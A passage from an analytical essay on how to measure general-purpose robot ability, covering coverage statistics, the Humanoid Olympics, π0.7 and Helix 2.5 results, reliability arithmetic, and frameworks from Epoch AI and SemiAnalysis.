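All this assumes that the range stays fixed, that tasks are drawn at random according to their agreed weights, and that every task has a clear pass or fail. It also assumes that nobody discards a task because the robot did badly on it, and that the maker gets only one try. If the maker could take a fresh test 20 times and publish the best result, a robot exactly at the bound would have a 64% chance of passing every task in at least one test.

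Most importantly, the robot must be finished before its maker learns the tasks, because the formula works only if the robot's abilities don't depend on which tasks come up. If the maker knows the tasks beforehand, a robot that can do those tasks and nothing else will pass every time. Two tasks announced in advance, such as baseball and then packing a suitcase, therefore give no useful lower bound on coverage. This can happen without cheating, because engineers who know the robot will have to pack a suitcase will choose a gripper that can work a zip.

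Testers can publish the whole range of tasks, provided that they keep the draw secret until the robot is frozen. A company may then train for every task on the list. If one robot can do them all, it counts as covering that range, though it may still be unable to do anything outside it.

If the robot gets a single attempt at each task, passing them all puts the bound on its average success rate, not on its coverage. A robot that succeeds 60% of the time at every task falls short of a 90% human standard on all of them, yet it will pass two single-attempt tasks 36% of the time. Repeated attempts solve this problem, but a robot that meets the standard can now fail by chance. If a pass requires at least nine successes in ten attempts, a robot exactly at the 90% standard fails about a quarter of its tasks, so it will pass ten in a row less than 5% of the time and will almost never pass 59.

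A sensible test therefore has to allow some failures. One failure in ten tasks lowers the bound from 74% to about 61%, and if one failure is allowed, it takes 93 tasks to establish 95% coverage. With 90 passes out of 100, the bound is about 84%. Testers can also have a person do the same tasks under the same rules to see how many failures bad luck alone would produce.

This arithmetic works even if the tasks are all ways to fold a towel, so testers have to account for relatedness earlier, when they draw up the range. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 tasks consist of picking something up and putting it down somewhere else. A robot that can do only those has 80% coverage. If the testers instead group related tasks into equally weighted families, with the 800 forming one family and the other 200 forming 40, the same robot's coverage falls to 2.4%.

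### The Humanoid Olympic Games

Benjie Holson's contest took the opposite approach. He announced the tasks first, then waited for companies to train robots for them. Other competitions had robots playing sports and dancing, but he thought people would rather have a robot that could do the laundry. In September 2025 he demonstrated 15 everyday tasks himself, in five events with three medals each.

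| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold | Physical Intelligence's medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Open a door with a round knob | Push through a self-closing door with a lever handle | Hold such a door open while going through it | Gold |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up | Bronze, silver |
| Basic tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Use a key | All three |
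| Fingertips | Roll up matching socks | Pick up dog mess with a bag | Peel an orange | Silver |
| Wet and greasy | Wipe a countertop | Clean peanut butter off the robot's own fingers | Wash a greasy pan | All three |

Holson told Scientific American that he started from what robots could already do with cameras, simple grippers and no sense of touch, and looked for tasks that would require more than that. According to the newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, he thought that spreading peanut butter and wiping glass needed force feedback, that keys and socks needed hands with many fingers, and that a robot cleaning its own gripper had to be waterproof. He expected the first bronze medals within a month or two, and more silver and gold over the following six months.

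Physical Intelligence beat that timetable with cameras and pincer grippers, and Holson conceded that he had been wrong on all three counts. He had not stressed some of the difficulties the robot faced. It had to turn the key around in its grippers without putting it down, and it had to separate two clinging plastic edges of the dog bag. The company also considered the sandwich harder than the key, while Holson had ranked the key as harder.

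The medal table makes the results look more general than they are. If its failures were independent, a robot with the company's average success rate of 52% would complete ten tasks in a row at most once in about 700 tries.

Each task also appears to have had its own fine-tuned policy. Physical Intelligence refers to "the policies for these tasks" and says it trained one for the T-shirt. Ai and colleagues later compared π0.7 with "specialists" fine-tuned from the older π0.6, including on the sandwich, door and inside-out shirt tasks from these games. The robot bodies also varied, with some tasks using a fixed robot and others a mobile one. So under the five-part definition, the medals belong to a collection of systems with one task each.

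π0.7 has since made some of these specialists unnecessary. With one set of weights and no fine-tuning for particular tasks, it roughly matched the specialists on the sandwich, the door and the shirt. It also matched separate specialists at making espresso, and beat them on speed at folding laundry and building boxes. All these tasks were in its training data, some of which came from the specialists' own attempts. It is nevertheless one system doing several quite different things, as the definition requires.

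Holson had believed that home robots were at least 15 years away, and he shortened that estimate to at least six. He did not shorten it further because a product can come many years after a laboratory video. Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he could not buy a ride in one until 2024.

Holson also decided that the tasks had been too easy, and set 15 new ones in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. Nothing in the first list had required speed, so a robot must now catch an egg tossed from at least three feet away, drive in a nail and throw a yo-yo. Some commenters had suspected that the cleaning robots were only waving the sponge about, so one task is to clean up a large ketchup spill without leaving any residue. Other tasks require strength and reach, such as putting a duvet into its cover. A robot has up to 46 minutes to do this, ten times as long as Holson took. It might also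 have to help a person carry a coffee table through a door, or sort a poker hand while hiding it from an opponent.

The new list is more varied, but its tasks are still fixed in advance. One of Holson's readers had objected to the first contest that a robot can be drilled in almost any task with enough good demonstrations, so set tasks may be a poor way to measure generality. Later events support this. In April 2026, GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) relayed a claim by the Chinese company Xingdong Era that it had beaten Physical Intelligence at three of the old tasks. Its robot reportedly peeled the orange without a tool and 35% faster, and learned the sock task from 32% fewer examples. Even if the claim is accurate, a robot's improvement on three tasks that had been public for seven months is little evidence that it could do a fourth.

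The objection has limits. Physical Intelligence points out that it did not choose the tasks, that they test varied abilities and that no robot had demonstrated them before. Results on these tasks are therefore better evidence than demonstrations a company designs itself, even though Physical Intelligence decided which of the 15 to attempt. If a modest, fixed amount of training works on ten tasks chosen by an outsider, it will probably work on an eleventh of the same kind.

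Drilling a robot on a particular task is also becoming easier. According to *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2*, Generalist claims that its model GEN-1 averages a 99% success rate with one hour of robot data per task, on tasks where earlier models reached 64%. The company attributes such gains to larger-scale pretraining, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). Sunday Robotics, which won the bronze medal for rolling socks, has reached the same view with its own model, ACT-2. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the company's recipe as "scale pretraining, then hill-climb with minimal in-house data".

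These are the makers' own figures. If they hold up, they show a great deal of transfer from pretraining to new tasks, but they also weaken tests whose tasks are announced in advance. At nine hours a task, which is more than Physical Intelligence usually needed, a company could prepare for a 15-task contest with 135 hours of data. At one hour a task, it could prepare for 1,000 tasks in about half a working year for one operator.

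In August 2026, Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress* (2026) reported that humanoids had broken sprint records but still struggled to hammer nails, a task on Holson's second list.

### Tasks absent from training

Better evidence of generality comes from tasks for which nobody trained the robot. π0.7 is one of the more thoroughly documented attempts at such tasks. Each training recording came with a description of the task and how the robot had done it, including its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. This let the company include clumsy and failed attempts in the data, then prompt the finished model for fast work of quality 5 with no mistakes.

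Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on several kinds of unfamiliar work. The simplest were short tasks for which the company had collected no robot data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker, wiping headphones and spinning a desk fan. π0.7 could do several of these on request. Across all the tests, its success rate was between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks, or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot, and often above 90% on tasks it had seen in training.

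The robot could not do longer tasks without help. Telling it to cook a sweet potato would not work, because the job has several stages and can take up to five minutes. Instead, a person coached it with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". With coaching, it could load and empty the air fryer and toast a bagel. The earlier models did very poorly even when coached.

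A robot that needs a person to name each step is not doing the task autonomously, so coached successes should not count towards coverage. The company then used the coaching sessions to train a second policy that issues the instructions itself. With this policy, the robot working alone roughly matched the coached robot on five tasks. Nobody had to steer its arms to produce new data. For an owner, talking a robot through a job a few times takes far less preparation than hours of teleoperation.

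In the most striking result, π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, although the company had no laundry data from them. Most of its laundry data came from small, light arms, while the UR5e arms are longer, heavier and harder to control precisely. The model gripped the cloth from directly above, whereas the operators of the small arms had tilted the gripper. Ten expert operators, also using the UR5e arms for this task for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time, and the model 80%. The operators made only 30 attempts, so the true rates could easily differ by ten percentage points. (No whole number of successes in 30 attempts gives 80.6%, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.) The result shows transfer between bodies rather than between tasks, because shirt folding was already a familiar task.

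It is hard to tell how new the other tasks were. The training data contained no robot loading an air fryer, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets. Ai and colleagues admit that they cannot be sure which tasks are unseen in such a large collection, because a related skill may appear under another label or as an incidental part of another task. They suspect that the model may be "remixing" what it has learned. They add that the distinction hardly matters in practice, because either way the robot does the job for the user without new data.

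That is a fair answer for the user, but it is less helpful for estimating coverage, because the company chose the tasks itself and most are kitchen or household jobs close to what the model had already learned. Drawing tasks at random would avoid the argument about novelty. If the range of tasks is broad enough, a robot can get credit for those it has encountered before, because the draw will also include plenty that it hasn't. π0.7 would not do well on such a test yet. Even if its success rate on every task were between 60% and 80%, as it was on these, its chance of completing all ten tasks in a draw, with one attempt at each, would be between 0.6% and 11%.

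## What human level means for physical work

π0.7 succeeded 60% to 80% of the time on tasks absent from its training. That would be dreadful for a person loading a dishwasher, but a professional baseball player who gets a hit in three at-bats out of ten is doing very well. A success rate tells us little about human level until testers have settled which person the robot is up against, what they are measuring, and how much preparation each side may have.

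### One robot, many verdicts

A hypothetical robot hits six of every ten gentle underarm pitches and none at 100 km/h. It takes 40 minutes to pack a suitcase. Nineteen times in twenty, it gets everything on the owner's list inside and the case shut, but something breaks on one trip in fifty. Engineers spent nine hours recording demonstrations for each task. The figures for people in this table are guesses, and each row from the fourth onwards changes one thing about the comparison with an untrained adult.

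| The test | Baseball | Packing a suitcase |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with an eight-year-old | Passes | Passes |
| Compare with an untrained adult | Passes on gentle pitches, if adults also hit about six in ten | Passes, if adults also forget something one trip in twenty |
| Compare with a professional | Fails, because it never hits a fast pitch | Fails, because a good valet rarely forgets anything |
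| Count time | No change, since a late swing is already a miss | Fails, at 40 minutes against 15 |
| Count quality | Fails if its hits only dribble a few metres | Fails if the shirts come out creased |
| Count damage | Passes, provided it keeps hold of the bat | Fails if adults break something only one trip in 200 |
| Count requests for help | Passes | Passes if it asks only what a friend would ask |
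| Give the adult nine hours' preparation too | Fails, since beginners improve quickly | Little change, since adults already know how to pack |

A professional is a poor default for the reference human because nobody is a professional at everything, so no human would meet the standard. A child sets a more attainable standard, and a robot as versatile as a nine-year-old would still be remarkable, but few households would let a nine-year-old use a hot pan unsupervised.

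An ordinary adult is the sensible choice, but "ordinary" has to be defined numerically. If the standard on each task is the median adult's performance, half of all adults fall below it on any given task, so the average adult's coverage is only 50%. Testers who want ordinary people to pass could instead use the level that nine adults in ten reach. The average adult's coverage is then 90%, and a robot with the same coverage does as well as the average adult. Either method requires testing a fair number of people. Figure's ten-hour package-sorting contest had only one intern, who may have been faster or slower than most interns.

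"Untrained" adults also have more practice at some tasks than others. Most have packed dozens of bags, but in many countries few have ever batted against a pitcher. A robot might pass at baseball before it passes at packing a suitcase simply because the adults it is compared with are beginners at baseball.

Whether a robot counts as human-level can depend as much on the measure as on the person it is compared with. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) describes a test in which the company's home robot, Memo, tried to fold 785 garments in homes it had never seen. It folded and stacked 99.1% of them without help. Graders then gave each finished fold up to five stars, taking off one for each kind of flaw, such as edges more than two inches out of line. The success rate drops to about 97.5% if a pass requires at least four stars, and to 73% if it requires a perfect fold. Sunday filmed Memo beside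 a person folding matching garments and judged the results similar, but the preview gives no star ratings for the person. Without those, it is hard to know which of the robot's three rates to compare with a human's.

A robot that seems to work at human level may no longer qualify once the help it receives is counted. Tau Robotics, a Californian start-up, sends humanoids to clean homes in San Francisco, and its eight robots have completed nearly 100 cleanings. According to TecnoAndroid's *Tau Robotics, umanoidi che puliscono casa gratis a San Francisco*, human operators steer them in real time through the robots' cameras, with some assistance from AI. Even if the robots leave floors as clean as a person would, their operators are doing much of the work.

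### What counts as preparation

GigaAI, a Chinese company, tested its SeeLight S1 robot in a model apartment in Wuhan. Shen and Du (2026), in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, report that it fetched bread, heated fried chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes. It had trained on site for just under a month, whereas a house guest could do the same on the first morning after being told where things were kept.

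Sunday allowed no training in its test homes. It argues that anyone who publishes a success rate should also publish the range of conditions and the "adaptation cost", meaning the extra data, training or human intervention that each new deployment needs. This is a good rule, but Sunday's figure of zero covers only the move to a new home. Before that, Memo's model had learned from a large collection of human movements and then practised folding on robots at the company.

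Without the human data, the same in-house practice produced a model that succeeded 96% of the time in familiar settings and 14% in unfamiliar ones. A buyer who saw only the 96% could not have known how badly the robot would do at home. With all of the human data, the model succeeded in all 50 attempts in each kind of setting.

The one hour of robot data per task that Generalist advertises for *GEN-1* is likewise only the last step in the model's preparation. Models trained from scratch on these tasks averaged 19% success, according to The Robot Report, so most of the preparation came before that hour.

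People bring years of general practice to a new task as well, so it seems fair to exclude a robot's general training from the preparation budget and count only what its makers add for a particular task or place, provided the reference human gets the same allowance. Makers can blur this line by including thousands of hours of laundry in the general training, although most adults also have a lot of practice folding laundry.

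### Forty jobs a day

A household robot might do 40 small jobs a day. If each job succeeds with probability *p*, and failures are independent, the chance of a day without any failure is *p*⁴⁰, which is only about 13% when *p* is 95%.

| Success on each job | Average number of failures | Days without a failure | The same, with one retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 a day | 13% | 75% |
| 99% | 2 in five days | 67% | 96% |
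| 99.9% | 1 in 25 days | 96% | 99.6% |

A person who fails at one of these jobs a month succeeds about 99.9% of the time. The robot succeeds 95% of the time, so it fails at about 60 a month, and its owner has to check its work and fix its mistakes every evening.

The last column shows how much recovery helps. Let *c* be the share of failures that the robot notices and can try again. It can retry after dropping a sock, for example, but not after dropping a wine glass. With one retry, its success rate rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*cp*. The table assumes that *c* is 0.9. If *c* is only 0.5, a robot that succeeds 95% of the time on the first try has a 35% chance of a clean day, not 75%.

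*Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the warehouse picking robots of 2015 to 2022, which moved objects from one bin to another. Makers eventually got them to succeed 99% of the time, but going from 99% to 99.99% was almost as hard as reaching 99%. About 40% of failures required a person to step in, and the line then stopped for six minutes on average. At 99%, a robot would fail five times in 500 picks, and two of those failures would stop the line for a total of 12 minutes. At 99.99%, it would fail once in 10,000 picks.

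A much lower success rate is good enough when a failed pick is easy to correct. Parcels are fairly uniform, so a robot that drops one can usually try again. In the SemiAnalysis estimates, a robot that attempts 550 parcels an hour and succeeds 95% of the time still moves about 520, and ten such robots do the work of 23 people. With the mixed goods of an online shop, where a failure often means that the robot cannot handle the object at all, 11 robots do the work of nine people.

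The severity of a failure can also matter more than its frequency. Suppose robot A fails at 5% of its 40 daily jobs, and the owner needs a minute to fix each failure, or two minutes a day on average. Robot B fails at only 0.1% of its 40 daily jobs, but each failure floods the kitchen and takes ten hours to clean up. That averages 24 minutes a day, even though robot B makes no mistakes on 96% of days. Some failures can't sensibly be measured in minutes. Popular Science points out that even a small risk of a laundry robot hitting or crushing a child would make it much less appealing. A test should therefore set a separate limit on serious harm that good performance on other jobs cannot offset.

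Real failures are also not independent. A robot that works perfectly on 19 days out of 20, and does nothing on the other because its internet connection is down, succeeds at 95% of its jobs too. But it gets through 95% of days without a failure, rather than the 13% expected if failures were independent. Testers should therefore run robots for whole days and report how the failures cluster.

### Epoch AI's fourteen tasks

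In *Where Autonomy Works*, an Epoch AI survey published in February, Rivière and Denain (2026) graded robots on 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each task, they assessed the best robot they could find, whatever its shape, on reliability, speed, cost and how well it coped with new objects and places. They left out robots that follow scripts or depend on a remote operator.

| Stage | What robots have done | Industry | Homes | Navigation |
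|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Fragments of the task | Assemble IKEA furniture | Cook simple meals | |
| Significant limits in the lab | Individual skills, with severe constraints | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects | Water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash | |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the task, fairly reliably, in controlled places | Sort packages | Fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom | |
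| Pilot deployment | Real work, in few places or limited form | | | Carry a person through a building; deliver food |
| Production deployment | Commercial work of proven economic value | Pick and place varied items | | Manoeuvre underwater |

Warehouse picking got the top grade because robots already work in warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, stows anything from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed and calls a person in the rare cases it can't handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, though an employee has to bring it to the right spot. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that reliability in such warehouses is over 99%, and possibly 99.9%. These are interview estimates, not published measurements, but at that level a robot can work all day without someone watching it.

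Among the household tasks, laundry came closest to human level. DYNA Robotics ran a robot for 24 hours without human intervention, and it folded more than 850 napkins at about 60% of human speed with a 99.4% success rate. Its robot at a commercial laundry folded over 200,000 towels in three months, and 99% of them met the quality standard. Clothes are harder to fold. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on items such as jeans, which took its robot at least ten times as long as a person. At those rates, a robot would have a 46% chance of folding 15 T-shirts without a failure and about a 1% chance of doing the same with 15 pairs of jeans. Rivière and Denain did not give laundry a higher grade because no company had commercially deployed a robot for the full range of ordinary clothes.

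Bedroom tidying got the same grade on weaker evidence. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, trained on data from about 104 homes, put things away, filled laundry baskets and made beds in other homes, but it often failed on the first try. Galaxea's R1 Lite robot followed instructions with 78% accuracy when making beds in a controlled setting.

The robot Zippy grilled meat for professional chefs at roughly 60% of human speed, but people peeled and chopped its ingredients beforehand. Other robots had made an omelette or a peanut butter sandwich, but none had made pasta or a salad, apart from specialised kitchen machines. Robots also needed help to assemble furniture. A robot at Berkeley held the planks of a simple IKEA shelf in position while a person drove all the screws, and the last plank had special handles for the robot to grip.

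The lower grades in the rest of the survey are mostly due to steps the robots did not complete. A humanoid watered plants at about half human speed, but it poured some water on the leaves and the floor. A one-armed robot could carry a rubbish bag out of a building by lift, taking about ten times as long as a person, but it could not tie the bag.

These grades measure readiness for use, which differs from human level. The requirements vary widely between tasks. A laundry robot may take ten times as long as an average person, a furniture robot four times as long and a delivery robot twice as long. Warehouse picking requires over 99% reliability, while a cooking robot may be less reliable than an average person. But the cooking robot must learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, which makes cooking appear further behind than it would if the task were to make one plate of spaghetti.

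### Results since February

Folding has improved the most since the survey. At its 99.1% success rate, Memo would fold a load of 15 garments without a failure about 87% of the time. Memo's maker ran this test itself and excluded socks and underwear, though it fixed the grading rules beforehand. Generalist's GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row, according to The Robot Report. If all 86 were successes and Generalist did not select its best run, the 95% lower bound on GEN-1's success rate is about 96.6%. Its run of more than 1,800 packed blocks supports a lower bound of about 99.8%, but packing blocks is a much easier job.

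Sunday then placed Memo in 20 real homes in the autumn. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that over several weeks Memo handled 1,860 garments in 121 folding sessions, with no hardware failures and no extra training for each home. It worked without remote control for 99.8% of the working time. This differs from a success rate, because a robot can fold a shirt badly without help. The average intervention lasted less than three minutes. If Memo worked at the speed Sunday measured in July, the trial took about 72 hours, including roughly nine minutes of remote control, so operators probably stepped in at least three times.

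Robots have also become faster at sorting packages. In Epoch's survey, Figure's robot was about four times slower than an average worker over an hour, but in its later ten-hour contest it nearly kept pace with the intern. Progress on whole household tasks is less even. Figure's robots completed 56% of their attempts at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

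### Slow hands and long hours

Rivière and Denain find that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. They do not consider this the main obstacle, partly because a robot can make up for being slow by working 20 hours a day. But at these speeds, a robot working 20 hours still does less than a person does in an eight-hour shift. In 20 hours, a robot three times slower than a person does 6.7 hours of human work, and one ten times slower does two hours.

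A robot working 20 hours a day matches a person's eight-hour shift only if it works at 40% of human speed or faster. Some single-purpose machines are fast enough. DYNA's napkin robot ran for 24 hours at 60% of human speed, doing the equivalent of 14.4 hours of human work. Gobano's towel robot ran for 18 hours at 68%, doing the equivalent of 12.2 hours. The remark therefore holds for the fastest single-purpose machines but not across the typical range.

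It also assumes that the robot can run for 20 hours and has enough work to fill them. According to the survey, wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours on a battery, and the best four-legged ones last about two. Some work, such as filling a restaurant's lunch orders, can't be spread over 20 hours because it has to be done at a particular time.

At home, slowness often does no harm. Memo takes an average of 2 minutes 19 seconds to fold a garment, including retries, so a load of 15 takes about 35 minutes, which hardly matters if the owner is at work. Rivière and Denain suggest that a robot working while its owner is away could be five times slower than a person without losing its value. In eight hours, such a robot would do 1.6 hours of human work, which is enough for most days. However, Shen and Du relay media reports from people who tried robot housekeeping services, where the robots often needed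 over ten minutes to fold one garment and could take more than five to tidy four books. At that rate, the same load would take over two and a half hours, and a messy flat might not be tidy by evening.

Whether a slow robot is useful for packing a suitcase depends on how soon the suitcase is needed. If a person needs 15 minutes, a robot ten times slower needs two and a half hours, which is fine the day before a trip but too slow when the taxi has already arrived.

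Hitting a ball doesn't allow that leeway, because being on time is part of the task. A robot that takes three times as long as a person to see a pitch and swing will miss, however many hours a day it practises. The pitcher can't compensate by throwing at a third of the speed, because the ball would hit the ground well before it reached the plate.

The definition should therefore include speed in each task's success condition. A folding task could end when the owner gets home, and a batting task when the ball passes the plate. A single rule for all tasks, such as "take at most twice as long as a person", would fail a slow but useful laundry robot and still be too lenient for a batter.

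### SemiAnalysis's five levels

Knuhtsen and colleagues define five levels of robot ability instead of a single threshold. A Level 0 robot repeats programmed movements in a space engineers have built around it, as a welding arm does. A Level 1 robot can pick up objects from varying positions, and a Level 2 robot can find its way across open ground, to inspect a refinery, for example. Level 3 adds basic handling, such as folding hotel towels or cooking pre-portioned ingredients. Level 4 covers delicate work that depends on force, such as finding a phone in a pocket or starting a screw on its thread. In July 2025, Knuhtsen and colleagues placed Level 2 in early production, Level 3 in early pilots and Level 4 in research.

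On this ladder, a job suits a Level 3 robot if it does not need great precision or speed, a failed attempt does no damage, and the robot does not need to feel force or weight. Laying clothes in a suitcase meets all these conditions. Pressing a jumper down over a pair of glasses does not, so packing includes both Level 3 and Level 4 work. Batting needs too much precision and speed for Level 3, but Level 4 is about delicacy, and no level covers a fast swing.

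The order of the levels is also doubtful. Each level is supposed to build on those below it, but Gobano's robot folds towels, a Level 3 job, without the Level 2 ability to move around. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe two separate abilities, agency and dexterity, and a single number doesn't show when a robot is strong in one and weak in the other.

The boundaries between levels depend on commercial viability, which makes the levels practical for investors but unsuitable as a measure of ability. If wages doubled, a robot could become worth buying, and so move up a level, without getting better at anything. The parcel and online-shop robots likewise have similar skills but very different financial returns.

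Level 4 has a different problem. It assumes that certain tasks require an understanding of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots have since turned keys and spread peanut butter guided only by cameras. Knuhtsen and colleagues acknowledge the debate over whether more video could replace touch. If it can, a task's level will change when engineers find another way to do it.

The levels' most serious weakness as a definition of general ability is that they do not count tasks. A robot that only folds laundry and a robot that does fifty household jobs could both be at Level 3, although the second would have far greater coverage. Knuhtsen and colleagues expected early home robots to be very restricted, perhaps doing only laundry. Memo's autumn trial fits that description, and one person who saw the results asked whether Memo could also iron or make a bed.

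## What counts as a human environment, and whether the body must be human-shaped

The definition requires a human environment, which excludes altering the space to help the robot, so testers need to know what they may not change. Memo folded laundry in real homes, but even a real home gets easier for a robot if someone moves the coffee table, takes up the rug and leaves every light on.

A workable rule is to allow an accommodation for the robot only if the occupants would make it for a person who came to do the same job. Most people would tell a new cleaner where the towels go, but they wouldn't widen a doorway.

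| | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Tell the robot which room is the bedroom | Move furniture, take up rugs, mark the floor |
| Objects | Use whatever is in the house | Add barcodes or special handles, swap glasses for plastic cups |
| Tools | Lend the household's own iron | Supply an iron with a grip made for the robot |
| Lighting | Let the robot switch on a lamp | Install brighter or more even lights |
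| People | Ask a child not to climb on the robot | Send everyone out, or hand the robot things it should fetch |

A factory where people work every day may not count as a human environment if it has been adapted for the robot. Market Business News describes a ten-month pilot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where a Figure 02 humanoid moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. For the pilot, BMW added safety barriers and partitions and improved the 5G coverage. The result is good evidence of the robot's endurance, but it tells us little about how the robot would perform in places that nobody has adapted. A robot may bring its own wireless router, which then counts as part of the system under test, but the building's network has to stay as it was.

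Ordinary places also change over the years. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that soft shipping packages and suction grippers have developed together, which has made parcels easier for robots to grab. Robots can therefore handle deliveries to an ordinary house more easily than before, even though nobody has altered the house. It seems reasonable to give a robot full credit for handling these parcels, since they are what people now receive, but comparisons of robots tested ten years apart should account for the change.

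### From the factory cell to a crowded room

A setting can be difficult because the robot has little information about it on arrival, or because a lot moves while the robot is working.

| Setting | Unknown on arrival | Moving during the task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed factory cell | Almost nothing | Only the machinery | An arm welding car bodies |
| Workplace adapted for the robot | Little | People, mostly behind barriers | Figure 02 at BMW |
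| Mapped building or familiar home | Where the small objects are | A few people | A robot trained in the home where it will work |
| Unfamiliar home | Layout, furniture and objects | Little, if nobody is in | Packing a suitcase in a stranger's bedroom |
| Unfamiliar place with people moving in it | Layout, furniture and objects | People, pets and whatever they carry | Clearing up during a children's party |

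The bedroom moves down to the last row if its owner is rushing about looking for a passport. A baseball field also belongs in that row, because the players and the ball move fast and opponents try to be unpredictable. In other ways the field is easier than a bedroom. The ground is open and mostly flat, and the bases are 27.4 metres apart on every full-size field, so a robot could know more about it in advance than about any stranger's bedroom. Coping with a baseball game would therefore not show that a robot could find somebody's pyjamas. Testers should report how unfamiliar the place is and how quickly and unpredictably things move in it, as well as its position on the scale.

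Two robots working together face a mild version of the difficulty of working in a crowded room. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two humanoids tidy a bedroom in two minutes, each adjusting to the other's movements. Working around another robot with the same goal is harder than working alone, but much easier than working around a toddler.

### Figure's thirty homes

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) identifies generalisation as the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility or dexterity, because every home has different objects in different places. Figure tried to measure generalisation on a larger scale. On 17 September 2026 its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where its Figure 03 humanoids were working without any new training. The robots were running a new model, Helix 2.5.

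*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of Figure's write-up, gives the fullest account of the test's design. Figure collected no data in the 30 homes. It set aside the toys, towels and bedding for the test before the experiments began, then used an AI model and human reviewers to check that none of them appeared in the data used to teach the tasks. The sofas, beds and folding surfaces were already in each house. Before each attempt, staff scattered the toys, dropped crumpled towels and messed up the bed.

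| Task | What counted as success | Time limit | Helix 2.5 | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidy a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Make a bed | Two pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place, duvet smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
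| All three | | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure reports a 9% success rate for the comparison model, but 35 out of 420 is 8.3%. Unfinished work earned no credit, and an attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) adds that Figure set the grading rules beforehand and that the evaluations were blind.

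The comparison isolates the effect of Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday things. Helix 2.5 learned from Index before it learned the three tasks, while the comparison model started from random numbers and learned only the tasks. Figure kept the architecture, the training method and its settings, the task data and the test conditions the same for both. If the company's reported results are right, the videos account for nearly all of the difference.

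Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that every 1,000 hours of video in Index include 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places. People record the video with a phone app and wearable cameras, and by September they were adding about 35 minutes of it every second, according to Леви's column *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. At that rate, Index grows by about 50,000 hours a day. Figure's check for familiar objects covered only the data used to teach the tasks, so a mass-produced toy from the test might well appear somewhere in Index. That wouldn't matter to an owner, but "never seen before" slightly overstates what the check showed.

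Figure used a separate model for each of the three tasks. It fine-tuned the same base model separately for towels, toys and beds, using data from other places, and used each resulting set of weights unchanged in every home. One robot could store all three sets, but the trial did not test whether it would choose the right one. Even if it always did, it would complete all three tasks in a row only about 17% of the time, assuming that failures are independent.

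The strict scoring also affects how the tasks compare. If the robot has the same independent chance of putting away each toy, it must succeed with each one about 94% of the time to clear all 14 toys 40% of the time. The same calculation for four towels gives 89% per towel. The robot may well have been more reliable with a toy than with a towel, even though tidying has the lowest score in the table. The comparison model's figure is about 81% per toy. By this estimate, Index cut failures per toy to a third, although it completed eight times as many rooms.

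The 56% total is an average, so it does not give Helix 2.5's coverage. Figure made about 14 attempts per home, with fewer than five at each task, which is too few to tell whether the robot was reliable at a task in any one home.

Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these are the company's own results and no independent reviewers have checked them. Three days after the announcement, 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reported that others in the industry denied that the model could generalise at all. Unless the figures are wrong, that claim is hard to reconcile with 237 completed tasks when it comes to new homes and objects. The critics may still be right about new tasks, because Figure trained the robot on all three tasks.

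Figure also published about four hours of video. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes footage in which the robot tidies a room in about a minute and a half, tries again from another angle after missing an object, and takes more than five minutes to fold four towels. During the tidying, a person hands the robot the basket. This help is minor, but a test of whether the robot can tidy a room alone would require it to get the basket itself.

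### How much training a new home requires

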